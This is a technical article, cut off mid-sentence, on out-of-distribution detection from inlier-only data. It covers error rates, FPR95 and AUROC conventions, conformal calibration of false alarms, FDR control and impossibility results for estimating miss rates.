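# Out-of-distribution detection when only inlier training data is available

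## The detection problem and its two errors

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether each input to a trained system comes from the same distribution as the training data. A detector usually runs alongside a classifier. When it flags an input, the classifier can abstain, or a person can take over the case. The task is unusual in machine learning because the training data contains only one of the two kinds of input the detector must tell apart.

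If a patient mistakenly sends a photograph of a carpet to a program that sorts skin photographs into eight diagnoses, the program will return one of the eight, because it has no output for "this is not skin." Clinical image collections contain pictures of things other than skin. According to *Deep Learning for Diagnostic Binary Classification of Multiple-Lesion Skin Diseases*, the database of the dermatology department at Aarhus University Hospital in Denmark held 19,641 images, some of which showed yellow patient identification slips or substances that cause contact eczema.

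A photograph of real skin showing a disease absent from the training set is harder to detect. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) reports on a public challenge in which 64 teams trained algorithms on 25,331 images of eight skin diseases. The test set also contained other diseases, which the algorithms were supposed to place in a ninth category, "not trained". They did so for 6% of these images, while expert dermatologists did so for 26%. The 25 best entries classified 47.1% of these images as malignant, which would lead to many needless biopsies in a clinic.

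### Two error rates and one total

Inliers are inputs from P, the distribution that generated the training photographs. Outliers are inputs from some other distribution, Q. In deployment, a fraction π of the inputs, called the outlier share, comes from Q, and the remaining 1 − π comes from P. A detector accepts or rejects each input, and the set A of inputs it accepts is its acceptance region. Most detectors give each input a numerical score for how unusual it looks and reject those that score above a threshold.

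Such a rule can fail by rejecting an inlier. The share of inliers it rejects, 1 − P(A), is the false-alarm rate. It can also fail by accepting an outlier, and the share of outliers it accepts, Q(A), is the miss rate. Statisticians will recognise type I and type II error. Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set the problem up in exactly that way, as a hypothesis test on a single input: the null hypothesis is that the input came from P, and the alternative is that it came from some member of a whole family of other distributions. Weighting each rate by how often its kind of input turns up gives the total error:

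total error = (1 − π) · (1 − P(A)) + π · Q(A)

The share of outliers matters a good deal and varies between datasets. *The degradation of performance of a state-of-the-art skin image classifier* reports that images of diseases the classifier wasn't trained on made up 1.3% of one test set and 10.3% of another. Google Research's *Does Your Medical Image Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?* cites a dermatological study in which hundreds of rare conditions together made up around 20% of cases.

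Suppose a detector has a false-alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 40%. If the fraction of images that are outliers is π = 1.3%, its total error is about 5.5%, and only one in seven rejected images is an outlier. At π = 20%, the total error is 12%, and three in four rejected images are outliers. A detector that accepts every image has a total error of exactly π, so at π = 1.3% its total error is lower than that of the first detector, which catches 60% of the outliers. It is therefore better to keep the two error rates separate, at least when a miss is worse than a false alarm.

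In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) point out that inlier data carries no information about π, which is unknown at training time. They therefore set a stricter requirement, that a learner come close to the smallest achievable weighted error for every weight between 0 and 1 at once.

### One term with samples and one without

In ordinary binary classification, training samples are available for both terms of the sum. The Aarhus researchers, for example, trained a small neural network on 200 skin and 200 non-skin images and measured 99% accuracy on held-out images of both kinds. That figure covers both errors, for slips and sensitizers. The carpet belongs to neither group, and it is unknown whether the network would have detected it.

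With inliers alone, the first term can still be estimated by holding back some inliers and counting how many the detector rejects. This count is also used to calibrate the threshold. The second term cannot be estimated this way because there are no samples from Q. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe the problem as ordinary learning from labelled examples in which a filter has removed all the data with one of the two labels. The learner makes up for the missing data with assumptions, which Garov and Chaudhuri express as a domain space, a set of pairs (P, Q) that the learner must be able to handle. The learner knows the set but not which pair it faces. If the set contains every possible pair, the learner has assumed nothing.

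"One-sided" has two easily confused meanings in discussions of this problem. It can mean that the data allow an estimate of only one error, as just described. It can also mean that the learner is allowed to make only one kind of error, for instance raising false alarms but never accepting an outlier. Any guarantee of this second kind comes from the domain space, since no sample of inliers could provide it.

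The problem is older than the deep-learning literature about it. In the 1990s, engineers wanted to monitor helicopter gearboxes, electric motors and nuclear plants, but they had plenty of recordings of normal running and few or none of the catastrophic states they wanted to detect. Moya and Hush coined the term "one-class classification" for this setting in 1996, and Nathalie Japkowicz titled her 1999 doctoral thesis *Concept-Learning in the Absence of Counter-Examples*. Novelty detection and anomaly detection are closely related. The phrase "out-of-distribution detection" became common after 2016, when Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed using a neural classifier's confidence as the score. Work under that name usually assumes that the inliers carry class labels, such as the eight diagnoses. As Fang and colleagues note, with a single class the task reduces to one-class novelty detection.

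### Two neighbouring tasks

Whether an input is an outlier and whether the classifier will get it wrong are different questions, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows. The carpet photograph is both an outlier and bound to be misdiagnosed. But a blurred photograph that could be a cat or a dog leaves a cat–dog classifier unsure of the label, even though the photograph is an inlier. The same classifier may confidently label an airplane "dog" if the airplane shares the features it uses to separate dogs from cats.

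A network that gets better at detecting outliers does not necessarily get better at detecting its own mistakes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of the same network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, one with standard training and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at telling the photographs from handwritten digits but worse at giving low confidence to its own mistakes on the photographs.

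Gröger, Weishaupt and colleagues (2026), in *Picking the Right Image to Classify*, studied skin cases with several photographs each, some with angles, distances or lighting absent from the model's training data. The model often misclassified these photographs, but its internal representations of them looked ordinary, so outlier scores did not flag them. Always choosing a correctly classified photograph where one existed would have raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by about 20 points on average. The best practical selection rule achieved at most about a quarter of that gain.

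A photograph in unfamiliar lighting can reasonably be called an outlier, since it comes from a different distribution. Whether it counts as one depends on what someone decides P covers, a choice the notation hides. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) observes that an earlier benchmark counted images with the same classes but shifted appearance as inliers, to reward classifiers that cope with them. It argues that in medicine a detector should often flag such images. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts skin images with ink marks or colour charts as outliers, but calls this an operational definition because a fixed boundary would presuppose a perfect detector.

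The other neighbouring task is testing whether a whole batch of inputs has shifted. Suppose the brightness of the photographs follows a normal distribution under P, and a new camera raises its mean by a tenth of a standard deviation. A detector that looks at one photograph at a time and rejects the brightest 5% of inliers will reject about 6% of the new ones, so it is close to useless for detecting this shift. But the average over 10,000 new photographs lies ten standard errors from the old mean, so a test on the batch will detect the shift with near certainty. Conversely, one carpet among 10,000 skin photographs is an obvious outlier but barely changes the batch average. A batch can also shift without containing any unusual input, for instance when a clinic starts to see more melanomas and fewer moles.

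### Support, density and VC dimension

The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that carries all of its probability. The support of a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is that interval, including its endpoints. The support of a normal distribution is the whole real line, so normally distributed inliers can take arbitrarily extreme values. If the supports of P and Q share no point, the rule that accepts exactly the support of P has a total error of zero for any π, but a finite sample of inliers does not determine the rule's boundary. If the supports overlap, the same input can come from either distribution, and in general every rule makes some mistakes.

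A density gives the probability per unit of volume within the support, so P(B) is the integral of the density over B. Volume is defined by a reference measure, and changing that measure changes the density. For example, if x is uniform between 0 and 1, its density is 1 everywhere in that interval. If the same quantity is recorded as y = x², the density of y is 1/(2√y), which equals 5 at y = 0.01 and 0.5 at y = 1. The inputs are the same, but the one at y = 0.01 now looks ten times as typical as the one at y = 1.

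The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension measures how flexible a family of sets is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family can split in every possible way. Intervals on a line can pick out every subset of two points but not every subset of three, because no interval contains the outer two and leaves out the middle one. Their VC dimension is therefore 2. In ordinary binary classification, a family can be learned from some number of samples fixed in advance exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Detection has no such guarantee, even when the VC dimension is adapted to pairs of distributions. Garov and Chaudhuri give a domain space of dimension 1 on which every learner fails.

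### Benchmark measures and their names

Researchers compare detectors by collecting a set of outliers for testing and, most often, reporting two numbers. The first is FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives. *In or Out?* (2023) defines it as the share of outliers that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of inliers. In the terms above, it is the miss rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

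The name FPR95 makes sense here only if inliers are the "positive" class, as *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, states. In medicine and most alarm systems, the unusual case is the positive one. Some detection papers also use this convention, so their FPR95 is the share of inliers rejected when the detector catches 95% of outliers.

| Quantity | Hypothesis testing | Inliers positive | Outliers positive |
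|---|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, 1 − P(A) | Type I error | 1 − true positive rate | False positive rate |
| Miss rate, Q(A) | Type II error | False positive rate | 1 − true positive rate |
| FPR95 | – | Miss rate at 5% false alarms | False-alarm rate at 5% misses |

FPR95 can differ widely depending on whether inliers or outliers are treated as positives. If inlier scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and outlier scores follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, FPR95 is 24% with inliers as positives and 12% with outliers as positives. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another and switch between the two definitions without saying so.

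The confusion persists. Gutbrod and colleagues state that outliers are their positive class, a convention they credit to OpenOOD, but they measure FPR95 at the threshold where 95% of inliers pass, which treats inliers as the positive class. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), correctly defines FPR95 as the share of outliers mistaken for inliers but then calls it a propensity for "false alarms", a term that would normally mean inliers flagged as outliers. To interpret a reported FPR95, a reader has to find out which group the 95% refers to.

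The other common metric is AUROC, the area under the curve that plots true positives against false positives as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen outlier as more unusual than a randomly chosen inlier, with ties counting half. It requires no choice of threshold, and Fang and colleagues note that it does not depend on π. Swapping the positive class also leaves it unchanged, provided the sign of the score flips too. However, a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many outliers. In the example with normal scores, the AUROC is 0.96, but 24% of outliers are accepted as inliers at the usual threshold.

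Some papers also report a "detection error", which *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (2021) computes as half the false-alarm rate plus half the miss rate. This is the total error at π = 1/2. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) also weights the two rates equally and reports the minimum. For the detector with 5% false alarms and 40% misses, the detection error is 22.5%, while the total error would be 5.5% to 12% at the outlier shares found in dermatology.

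All of these measures except the false-alarm rate need a sample from a particular Q, and their values apply only to that Q. Anthony and colleagues tested a common detector on skin images with ink marks. The detector, which scores an image by its distance from the training data in the network's feature space, had an AUROC 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink.

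## Estimating the false-alarm rate from inliers

Held-back inliers can be used both to measure a detector's false-alarm rate and to set it in advance. The developer randomly splits the inliers into a training set and a calibration set, and fits the score on the training set alone. For skin photographs, this could mean training a network and scoring each photograph by its distance from the training photographs in the network's feature space. The developer then scores every calibration photograph and sets the threshold near the 95% quantile of these scores, so that about 5% of them lie above it.

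The calibration set must be separate from the training set because a score is usually lower on the inliers used to build it than on new ones. Suppose the score is the distance to the nearest training photograph. Every training photograph is at distance zero from itself, so the 95% quantile of the training scores is zero. A detector with that threshold rejects every new photograph except exact copies, so its false-alarm rate is close to 100% instead of 5%. A milder version of the same error occurs when the developer tries several scores on the calibration set and keeps the one with the tightest acceptance region. Calibration also fails for algorithms that have no fixed scoring function after training. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) lists the outlier detectors ECOD and COPOD among these.

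Holding out inliers for calibration leaves fewer for fitting the score. A developer short of data can divide the inliers into ten parts and, for each part, fit the score on the other nine and then score the part left out. Every inlier is then used for both fitting and calibration, but the guarantee on the false-alarm rate is weaker than the exact one available for a single split.

### The conformal p-value

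The exact guarantee comes from conformal inference, a family of methods that rank a new input's score among the scores of held-out data. For a calibration set of n inliers, and with higher scores meaning more unusual inputs, the conformal p-value of an input x is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the score of x) / (n + 1)

A small p-value means few calibration inliers look as unusual as x. The detector rejects x when p(x) ≤ a, where a is the false-alarm rate the user will accept.

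This rule rejects an inlier with probability at most a. The proof needs only that the calibration inliers and the new inlier are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 inputs is equally probable. Independent draws from the same P satisfy this. Because the training set alone determined the score, the n + 1 scores are exchangeable too. Assume first that no two are equal, and rank them from the largest (rank 1) to the smallest (rank n + 1). By symmetry, the new score has the same probability, 1/(n + 1), of holding each rank. If it holds rank r, then r − 1 calibration scores are larger, so its p-value is r/(n + 1), and the detector rejects it when r ≤ a(n + 1). The number of ranks that meet this condition is a(n + 1) rounded down, written ⌊a(n + 1)⌋. Therefore

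probability of rejecting an inlier = ⌊a(n + 1)⌋ / (n + 1) ≤ a

Ties can only make the rule more conservative. The p-value counts every tied calibration score as at least as large as the test score, so it is never smaller than it would be if ties were broken at random.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that scored above all the calibration inliers would have a p-value of zero, and the detector would reject it at any a, however small, even though an inlier scores that high with probability 1/(n + 1). With the 1 included, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a detector with fewer than 19 calibration inliers can never reject anything at a = 5%.

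The proof holds however poor the score is. If the score is a random number drawn afresh for each photograph, the detector rejects 5% of inliers, as intended, but also only 5% of carpets, so its miss rate is 95%. If the score is the same for every photograph, every p-value equals 1, so the detector raises no false alarms and misses every outlier. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) make the same point in *The Signal in the Noise* about a detector that uses a generative model to turn each image back into noise and then tests whether the noise looks normally distributed. A poorer model should raise the detector's miss rate, but calibration on inliers keeps its false-alarm rate unchanged.

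### How far one calibration set can be off

With n = 1,000 and a = 5%, a(n + 1) is 50.05, so the detector rejects inputs of rank 1 to 50. This is the same as setting the threshold at the 50th largest calibration score and rejecting every input that scores above it. The probability of a false alarm is 50/1001, just under 5%.

The 5% false-alarm probability is an average over possible calibration sets. If a hospital calibrates once and keeps the threshold for years, its long-run false-alarm rate is the share of P that scores above that threshold. That rate will be somewhat higher or lower than 5%, depending on which inliers were in the calibration set.

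This rate has an exact distribution if the score varies continuously. Each calibration inlier has some share of P that scores higher than it does, and these 1,000 shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The rate at the 50th largest score is the 50th smallest share, which follows a Beta(50, 951) distribution. In general, the k-th smallest of n shares follows Beta(k, n + 1 − k). This distribution does not depend on P or the score, so it is the same for skin photographs and gearbox recordings.

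For Beta(50, 951), 95% of calibration sets give a false-alarm rate between 3.7% and 6.4%. Slightly under half give a rate above 5%. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the variance is about a(1 − a)/(n + 2), so halving the standard deviation takes about four times as many inliers.

| Calibration inliers | 95% range at a = 5% | 95% range at a = 1% |
|---|---|---|
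| 100 | 1.6% to 9.9% | 0.03% to 3.6% |
| 1,000 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The false-alarm rate is more uncertain relative to its target when the target is low, because fewer calibration scores lie beyond the threshold. With 1,000 inliers and a target of a = 1%, only ten scores determine the threshold.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration points as a rule of thumb. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows how to calculate the number needed for a chosen tolerance and confidence level. Using a normal approximation, keeping the false-alarm rate within one percentage point of 5% with 95% probability requires about 1,800 inliers.

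A user who wants assurance about their particular calibration set can also raise the threshold. Setting it at the 41st largest of 1,000 calibration scores instead of the 50th keeps the long-run false-alarm rate at or below 5% for more than 90% of calibration sets. This guarantee applies to a single threshold chosen in advance. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) derives a correction that holds for all thresholds at once, so the user may pick one after seeing the scores. This correction is more conservative. With 1,000 calibration inliers and 90% confidence, it raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

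### Many inputs, one calibration set

In deployment, thousands of inputs share the same calibration set, which makes their p-values dependent. If the calibration set happens to contain few high scores, every new inlier tends to get a smaller p-value than it should. Bates and colleagues prove that with n calibration examples, the p-values of any two inliers have a correlation of 1/(n + 2), which is about 0.001 for n = 1,000.

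Even such a small correlation matters when a test adds up evidence over many inputs. With n calibration inliers, the variance of a sum over m inputs is about 1 + m/n times what it would be if the terms were independent, so with 3,000 inputs and 1,000 calibration inliers it is about four times as large. Fisher's combination test, which adds the logarithms of the p-values to decide whether a batch contains any outliers, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues calculate that, for large batches with this ratio of inputs to calibration inliers, a Fisher test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm on 20.5% of batches with no outliers. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the false-alarm rate is at least 71.7%.

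A user who screens inputs one by one worries instead about the share of alarms that are false, which was six out of seven in the earlier example with 1.3% outliers. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of inliers among the rejected inputs, counted as zero when the detector rejects nothing. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR below a target q by adapting the threshold to the batch. It sorts the batch's m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kq/m, and rejects the inputs with the k smallest p-values.

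A detector that rejects every p-value up to t should raise at most m·t false alarms on average. With t = kq/m, that is at most kq false alarms, or a share q of the k rejections. A full proof also has to account for the fact that k depends on the p-values and that the p-values depend on one another. Bates and colleagues show that the shared calibration set only creates dependence in which a larger p-value for one inlier makes larger p-values for the other inputs more likely. Statisticians already knew that the procedure works under this condition. The FDR is then at most (1 − π)q, where π is the share of outliers in the batch.

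Suppose a batch of 10,000 skin photographs contains 130 outliers, of which 78 score above every calibration inlier and 52 look ordinary. A fixed threshold at a = 5% would produce about 490 false alarms. With 10,000 calibration inliers and q = 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure would reject about 86 photographs, about 8 of them inliers. With only 1,000 calibration inliers, it would usually reject nothing. The smallest possible p-value would then be 1/1001, and the procedure can reject inputs at that value only if at least 100 of them have it. Here only about 88 would, the 78 outliers and roughly ten inliers. A short, reliable list of alarms from a large batch therefore requires a large calibration set.

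The FDR is calculated only from the inputs that the detector rejects, so it leaves out the 52 ordinary-looking outliers. Bates and colleagues ran the procedure on seven standard data sets, using isolation forests, which score an input by how quickly random cuts separate it from the rest of the data. In each test set, 10% of the inputs were outliers, and the target FDR was 20%. They also applied a correction that estimates the share of inliers and loosens the threshold accordingly.

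| Data set | FDR | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| ALOI (images of objects) | 2.5% | 100% |
| Cover (forest plots) | 9.9% | 98.8% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 82.4% |
| Digits (handwriting) | 20.2% | 58.3% |
| Credit card (fraud) | 19.1% | 32.1% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 19.4% | 24.6% |
| Shuttle (sensor readings) | 19.6% | 1.9% |

The FDR stayed at or below about 20% on all seven data sets, while the miss rate ranged from 2% to 100%. On the ALOI data, the detector met the target by rejecting almost nothing. Someone with only the inliers could have promised the same FDR for every data set, but could not have distinguished the Shuttle detector from the ALOI one.

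The FDR is also an average, and it can be higher for a particular calibration set. For one in ten calibration sets, the FDR on the mammography data was above 28.6%. The corrected p-values lowered this figure to 17%, but they raised the average miss rate from 82.4% to 94.1%, and on the digits from 58.3% to 90.4%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) instead derives simultaneous upper bounds on the actual proportion of false alarms, using the joint distribution of the inliers' p-values, which depends only on the size of the calibration set and the number of inliers in the batch.

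### A monitor for tabular models

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) applies the ranking argument to whole batches. A PFN, or prior-fitted network, is a model pretrained on millions of synthetic tables. Given a table of labelled rows and some new rows, it predicts the new rows' labels without further training. Its accuracy can drop when the new rows differ from the labelled ones, and the user may not notice.

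The monitor takes a batch of 128 unlabelled rows and a small set of labelled inliers, called the anchor. It retrains the last part of the network for 50 steps to contradict the network's original predictions on the batch while staying correct on the anchor. If the batch resembles the anchor, these two aims conflict and the loss on the anchor stays high. If the batch is different enough, they conflict less and the loss falls, so a low loss indicates a shift. Nguyen and colleagues record the loss for 50 batches of inliers and raise an alarm when a new batch's loss falls below the 5% quantile of those losses.

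They prove that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% + 1/51, or 7.0%. In 240 rounds without any shift on each of six data sets, the average false-alarm rate was between 6.4% and 6.8%, depending on the test conditions, and individual data sets ranged from 5.2% to 7.5%. Simple counting explains why the averages are above 5%. An inlier batch falls below the third-lowest of 50 losses with probability 3/51, or 5.9%, and below the fourth-lowest with probability 4/51, or 7.8%. Common software interpolates the 5% quantile of 50 numbers between those two. The p-value rule described above would use the second-lowest loss, for a rate of 3.9%. (An appendix to the paper also gives a bound of exactly 5% for a cut-off at the third-lowest loss, but that argument miscounts the ranks by one.)

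These rates are also averages. With the cut-off at the third-lowest of 50 losses, a single user's long-run rate follows a Beta(3, 48) distribution, so 95% of users would have a rate between about 1% and 14%. Fifty calibration batches are few, and each one requires several seconds of retraining.

On six of seven data sets where the shift reduced accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, the monitor caught at least 99% of shifted batches with the better of two networks, TabPFN and TabICL. On the seventh, heart disease records from different hospitals, it caught 71%. Picking the better network after the fact inflates these results. With TabPFN, the monitor caught only 19% of shifted batches of tissue slides and 46% in a test with bird photographs. Nguyen and colleagues also used known outliers to choose a learning rate for each data set, and they acknowledge that the false-alarm guarantee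 does not cover this choice. A single learning rate fixed in advance, which the guarantee does cover, lowered the average AUROC by only 0.005, but in the worst case the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.769.

The monitor also raised alarms about shifts that did little or no harm to accuracy. On bank marketing data, where accuracy fell by 4.4 points, it flagged at least 98% of shifted batches with either network. On diabetes data, where accuracy improved, it flagged at least 92%. These are not false alarms in the statistical sense, because the batches did not come from P. A user who cares only about accuracy would still call them false, and calibrating on inliers does not limit how often such alarms occur.

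### The condition on deployed inliers

Every guarantee in this section requires deployment inliers to come from the same P as the calibration inliers. The new camera described earlier shifted the mean brightness by a tenth of a standard deviation and barely changed the share of rejected photographs. A shift of half a standard deviation in normally distributed scores would raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to 12.6%. Collecting more photographs from the old camera wouldn't correct this, because they only make the estimate of the old threshold more precise.

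The realised false-alarm rate varies more when the calibration inliers depend on one another. For example, 1,000 photographs made up of ten near-identical shots of each of 100 patients contain little more information than 100 photographs, so the realised rate varies far more than Beta(50, 951) implies. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the Beta distribution as a benchmark and measures how far the realised rates depart from it when the data are not independent draws from one distribution.

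If the inliers have changed in a known way, the user can give more weight to the calibration scores that best represent the new conditions. Hennhöfer and colleagues describe this method, which requires the ratio between the new and old inlier densities. The method cannot correct for regions where the calibration set has no data. The ratio is also hard to estimate in outlier detection, because the new inputs are unlabelled and some may be outliers.

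A user can watch for a change in the inputs by tracking the p-values over time. One method, a conformal martingale, keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each input, it multiplies the score by a factor that is large for small p-values and averages 1 when the p-values are uniform. If the inputs are still exchangeable and each p-value is valid given the earlier ones, the score has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. P-values from a single fixed calibration set don't strictly meet the second condition, so for them the 1% is only approximate. P-values shrink both when the inliers change and when outliers become more common, so if the score reaches 100, someone has to look at the photographs to find out which has happened.

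## Why inlier data says nothing about the miss rate

Calibration controls the false-alarm rate for any score, even a random one, because that rate depends only on the inlier distribution P and the threshold. The miss rate depends on how the outliers are distributed, and a sample from P contains no information about their distribution.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a finished detector, such as one that screens photographs for the skin classifier, could be used in either of two worlds where the inliers follow the same distribution P. In world 1, every outlier is a photograph of a rare skin disease that looks so much like a common one that the detector accepts it, so the miss rate is 1. In world 2, every outlier is a photograph of a carpet, which the detector rejects, so the miss rate is 0.

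Suppose a developer estimates the miss rate from n inliers by any method. The n photographs have the same distribution in both worlds, so the estimate m does too. Its error is 1 − m in world 1 and m in world 2, and these two errors add up to 1 for every sample. Their averages over all samples also add up to 1, so in at least one world the average error is at least 1/2, however large n is. A developer who ignores the data and always answers "50%" has an error of exactly 1/2 in both worlds, which is the smallest worst-case average error any method can achieve.

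Inlier data can't give an informative confidence interval for the miss rate either. Mixing the two kinds of outlier in different proportions can produce any miss rate from 0 to 1, but the interval has the same distribution for every mixture because it is computed only from inliers. To contain the true miss rate at least 95% of the time for every Q, the interval must contain 0 in at least 95% of samples and 1 in at least 95% of samples. It therefore contains both 0 and 1, and everything in between, in at least 90% of samples.

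A larger calibration set gives a more precise estimate of the false-alarm rate because sampling error shrinks as data accumulate. The extra inliers don't reduce the error in the miss rate, because they look the same whatever the outliers are like. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified, meaning that different values of it fit the same distribution of data. *One-Class Classification* (2013), a review of the field, concludes that measuring a detector's performance requires at least a limited amount of outlier data.

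Even knowing P exactly would not help. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (El-Yaniv and Nisenson, 2010) treats detection as a game in which the learner knows P and an adversary picks the outlier distribution Q. The learner may reject each input with some probability, as long as the false-alarm rate stays at or below a limit such as 5%. The average rejection probability over inliers is then at most 5%, so at least one input has a rejection probability of 5% or less, and the adversary puts all the outliers there. The lowest miss rate the learner can guarantee is therefore 95%, which it achieves by rejecting a random 5% of the inputs that P can produce. If the learner must always accept or always reject a given input, it has to accept at least one, and the adversary can raise the miss rate to 100% by choosing that input.

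### Why a better model does not settle it

A generative model of the inliers estimates their density p(x). By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is an outlier depends on the ratio of the outlier density q(x) to p(x), and even a perfect model supplies only p(x). Li and colleagues illustrate this with inliers from N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and outliers from N(2, 1). The exact model of the inliers ranks inputs by their distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far to the left of 0 fits the inliers badly, but it gives higher outlier scores to inputs further right, and its AUROC is 0.92, the highest any detector can reach. If the outliers came from N(−2, 1) instead, the exact model would still score 0.86 but the badly fitted one would score 0.08, and the developer cannot tell from the inliers which case applies.

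With images too, a model that fits the inliers worse can detect outliers better. Li and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to a network's features for each class of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. As they gradually replaced the fitted covariances with the identity matrix, the fit to the inliers worsened and detection steadily improved. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) generated their inliers from an image model so that they knew P exactly. They then trained a second model briefly on 40,000 of those images and used photographs of celebrities as outliers. The true P gave an AUROC of 0.96, and the second model, which fitted the inliers less well, gave 0.98.

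More inlier training data can make detection worse. Some detectors score an input using the uncertainty about a classifier's parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, and in a three-class experiment by Li and colleagues, detection got worse as it shrank.

Information about Q did help. When Li and colleagues used the outliers to choose which directions in feature space to measure distance along, AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the 32 directions that worked best for one set of outliers made detection of other sets worse. Larger networks trained on more varied data tend to score better on benchmarks because they learn more features, but whether those features separate P from the outliers a particular hospital will encounter depends on Q.

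### How overlap limits every detector

Suppose now that the developer does know Q. The detection rate is 1 − Q(A) and the false-alarm rate is 1 − P(A), so

detection rate − false-alarm rate = P(A) − Q(A) ≤ TV(P, Q)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when some set has probability 1 under P and 0 under Q. If both have densities, the set that attains the maximum consists of the inputs where p(x) is at least q(x). A detector with a false-alarm rate of a therefore has a miss rate of at least 1 − a − TV, however much its builder knows.

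The total variation distance (TV) also limits AUROC, which can be at most ½ + TV − TV²/2. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives this bound as the AUROC of the best possible detector, but that detector's AUROC can be lower. For N(0, 1) against N(3, 1), TV is 0.87 and the bound is 0.991, while the best achievable AUROC is 0.983.

Computing features from an input can reduce the distance between the inlier and outlier distributions but not increase it, so the two can overlap in a network's features even when they don't overlap in the images. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A standard score based on distance in feature space reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance, because training had not required features that separate dogs from cats. They also trained a linear classifier on the features of larger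 networks, using both inliers and outliers, to measure how well those features could separate the two. Even with the largest network they tested, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult set of outliers was more than 5 points below perfect. They call this shortfall irreducible, although a non-linear detector might reduce it.

### A worked example

Let the inlier distribution P be N(0, 1), and let the detector reject x when it lies more than 1.96 from 0. The false-alarm rate is 5%. The detector misses 15% of outliers from N(3, 1), because they fall within 1.96 of 0. It misses practically all outliers from N(0, 0.1²), because it would reject only those more than 19.6 standard deviations from their mean. A sensor stuck near its usual reading would produce outliers like these.

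The table compares this detector with one that rejects only x above 1.645 and also has a 5% false-alarm rate. The fourth column gives the lowest miss rate any detector could reach at that false-alarm rate if its builder knew Q.

| Outliers | Miss rate, rejecting beyond ±1.96 | Miss rate, rejecting above 1.645 | Lowest possible miss rate | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(3, 1) | 15% | 9% | 9% | 0.87 |
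| N(−3, 1) | 15% | 100% | 9% | 0.87 |
| N(1, 1) | 83% | 74% | 74% | 0.38 |
| N(0, 0.1²) | 100% | 100% | 53% | 0.80 |

The miss rate ranges from 9% to 100%, while the inliers and any estimate made from them stay the same. For outliers drawn from N(0, 0.1²), the best detector at 5% false alarms rejects inputs within 0.063 of 0, the opposite of the usual rule. At 17% false alarms, rejecting everything within 0.216 of 0 catches 97% of these outliers.

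Zhang and colleagues prove that every score has a blind spot of this kind if many inputs share the same score. Replacing each inlier with another input that has the same score, chosen by some rule other than sampling from P, gives a new distribution Q whose scores are distributed exactly like those of P. At any threshold, the detection rate on Q therefore equals the false-alarm rate. In their example, P has two independent N(0, 1) coordinates and the score is the density, which depends only on the distance from the centre. Outliers on the diagonal line through the centre then have the same score distribution as inliers if their distances from the centre are distributed the same way. Jaziri and colleagues construct two outlier distributions that a given score cannot separate from P or from each other.

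The diagonal also shows why total variation (TV) is a better measure of overlap than the supports. The diagonal lies entirely within the support of P, but a detector that rejects exactly the points on it makes no errors, because an inlier lands there with probability zero. Errors are unavoidable only when TV is below 1, and here it equals 1. This is a counterexample to the statement by Zhang and colleagues that every test must make errors if outliers can fall within the support of P.

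### The no-free-lunch theorem in the GradPCA paper

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, propose a detector that checks whether a network's gradients for an input resemble its gradients for the training classes. An appendix contains a short impossibility theorem: for any detector and any fixed P, there is a Q on which the detector does no better than random guessing. Write f for the false-alarm rate and d for the detection rate. If half the inputs are outliers, the total error is

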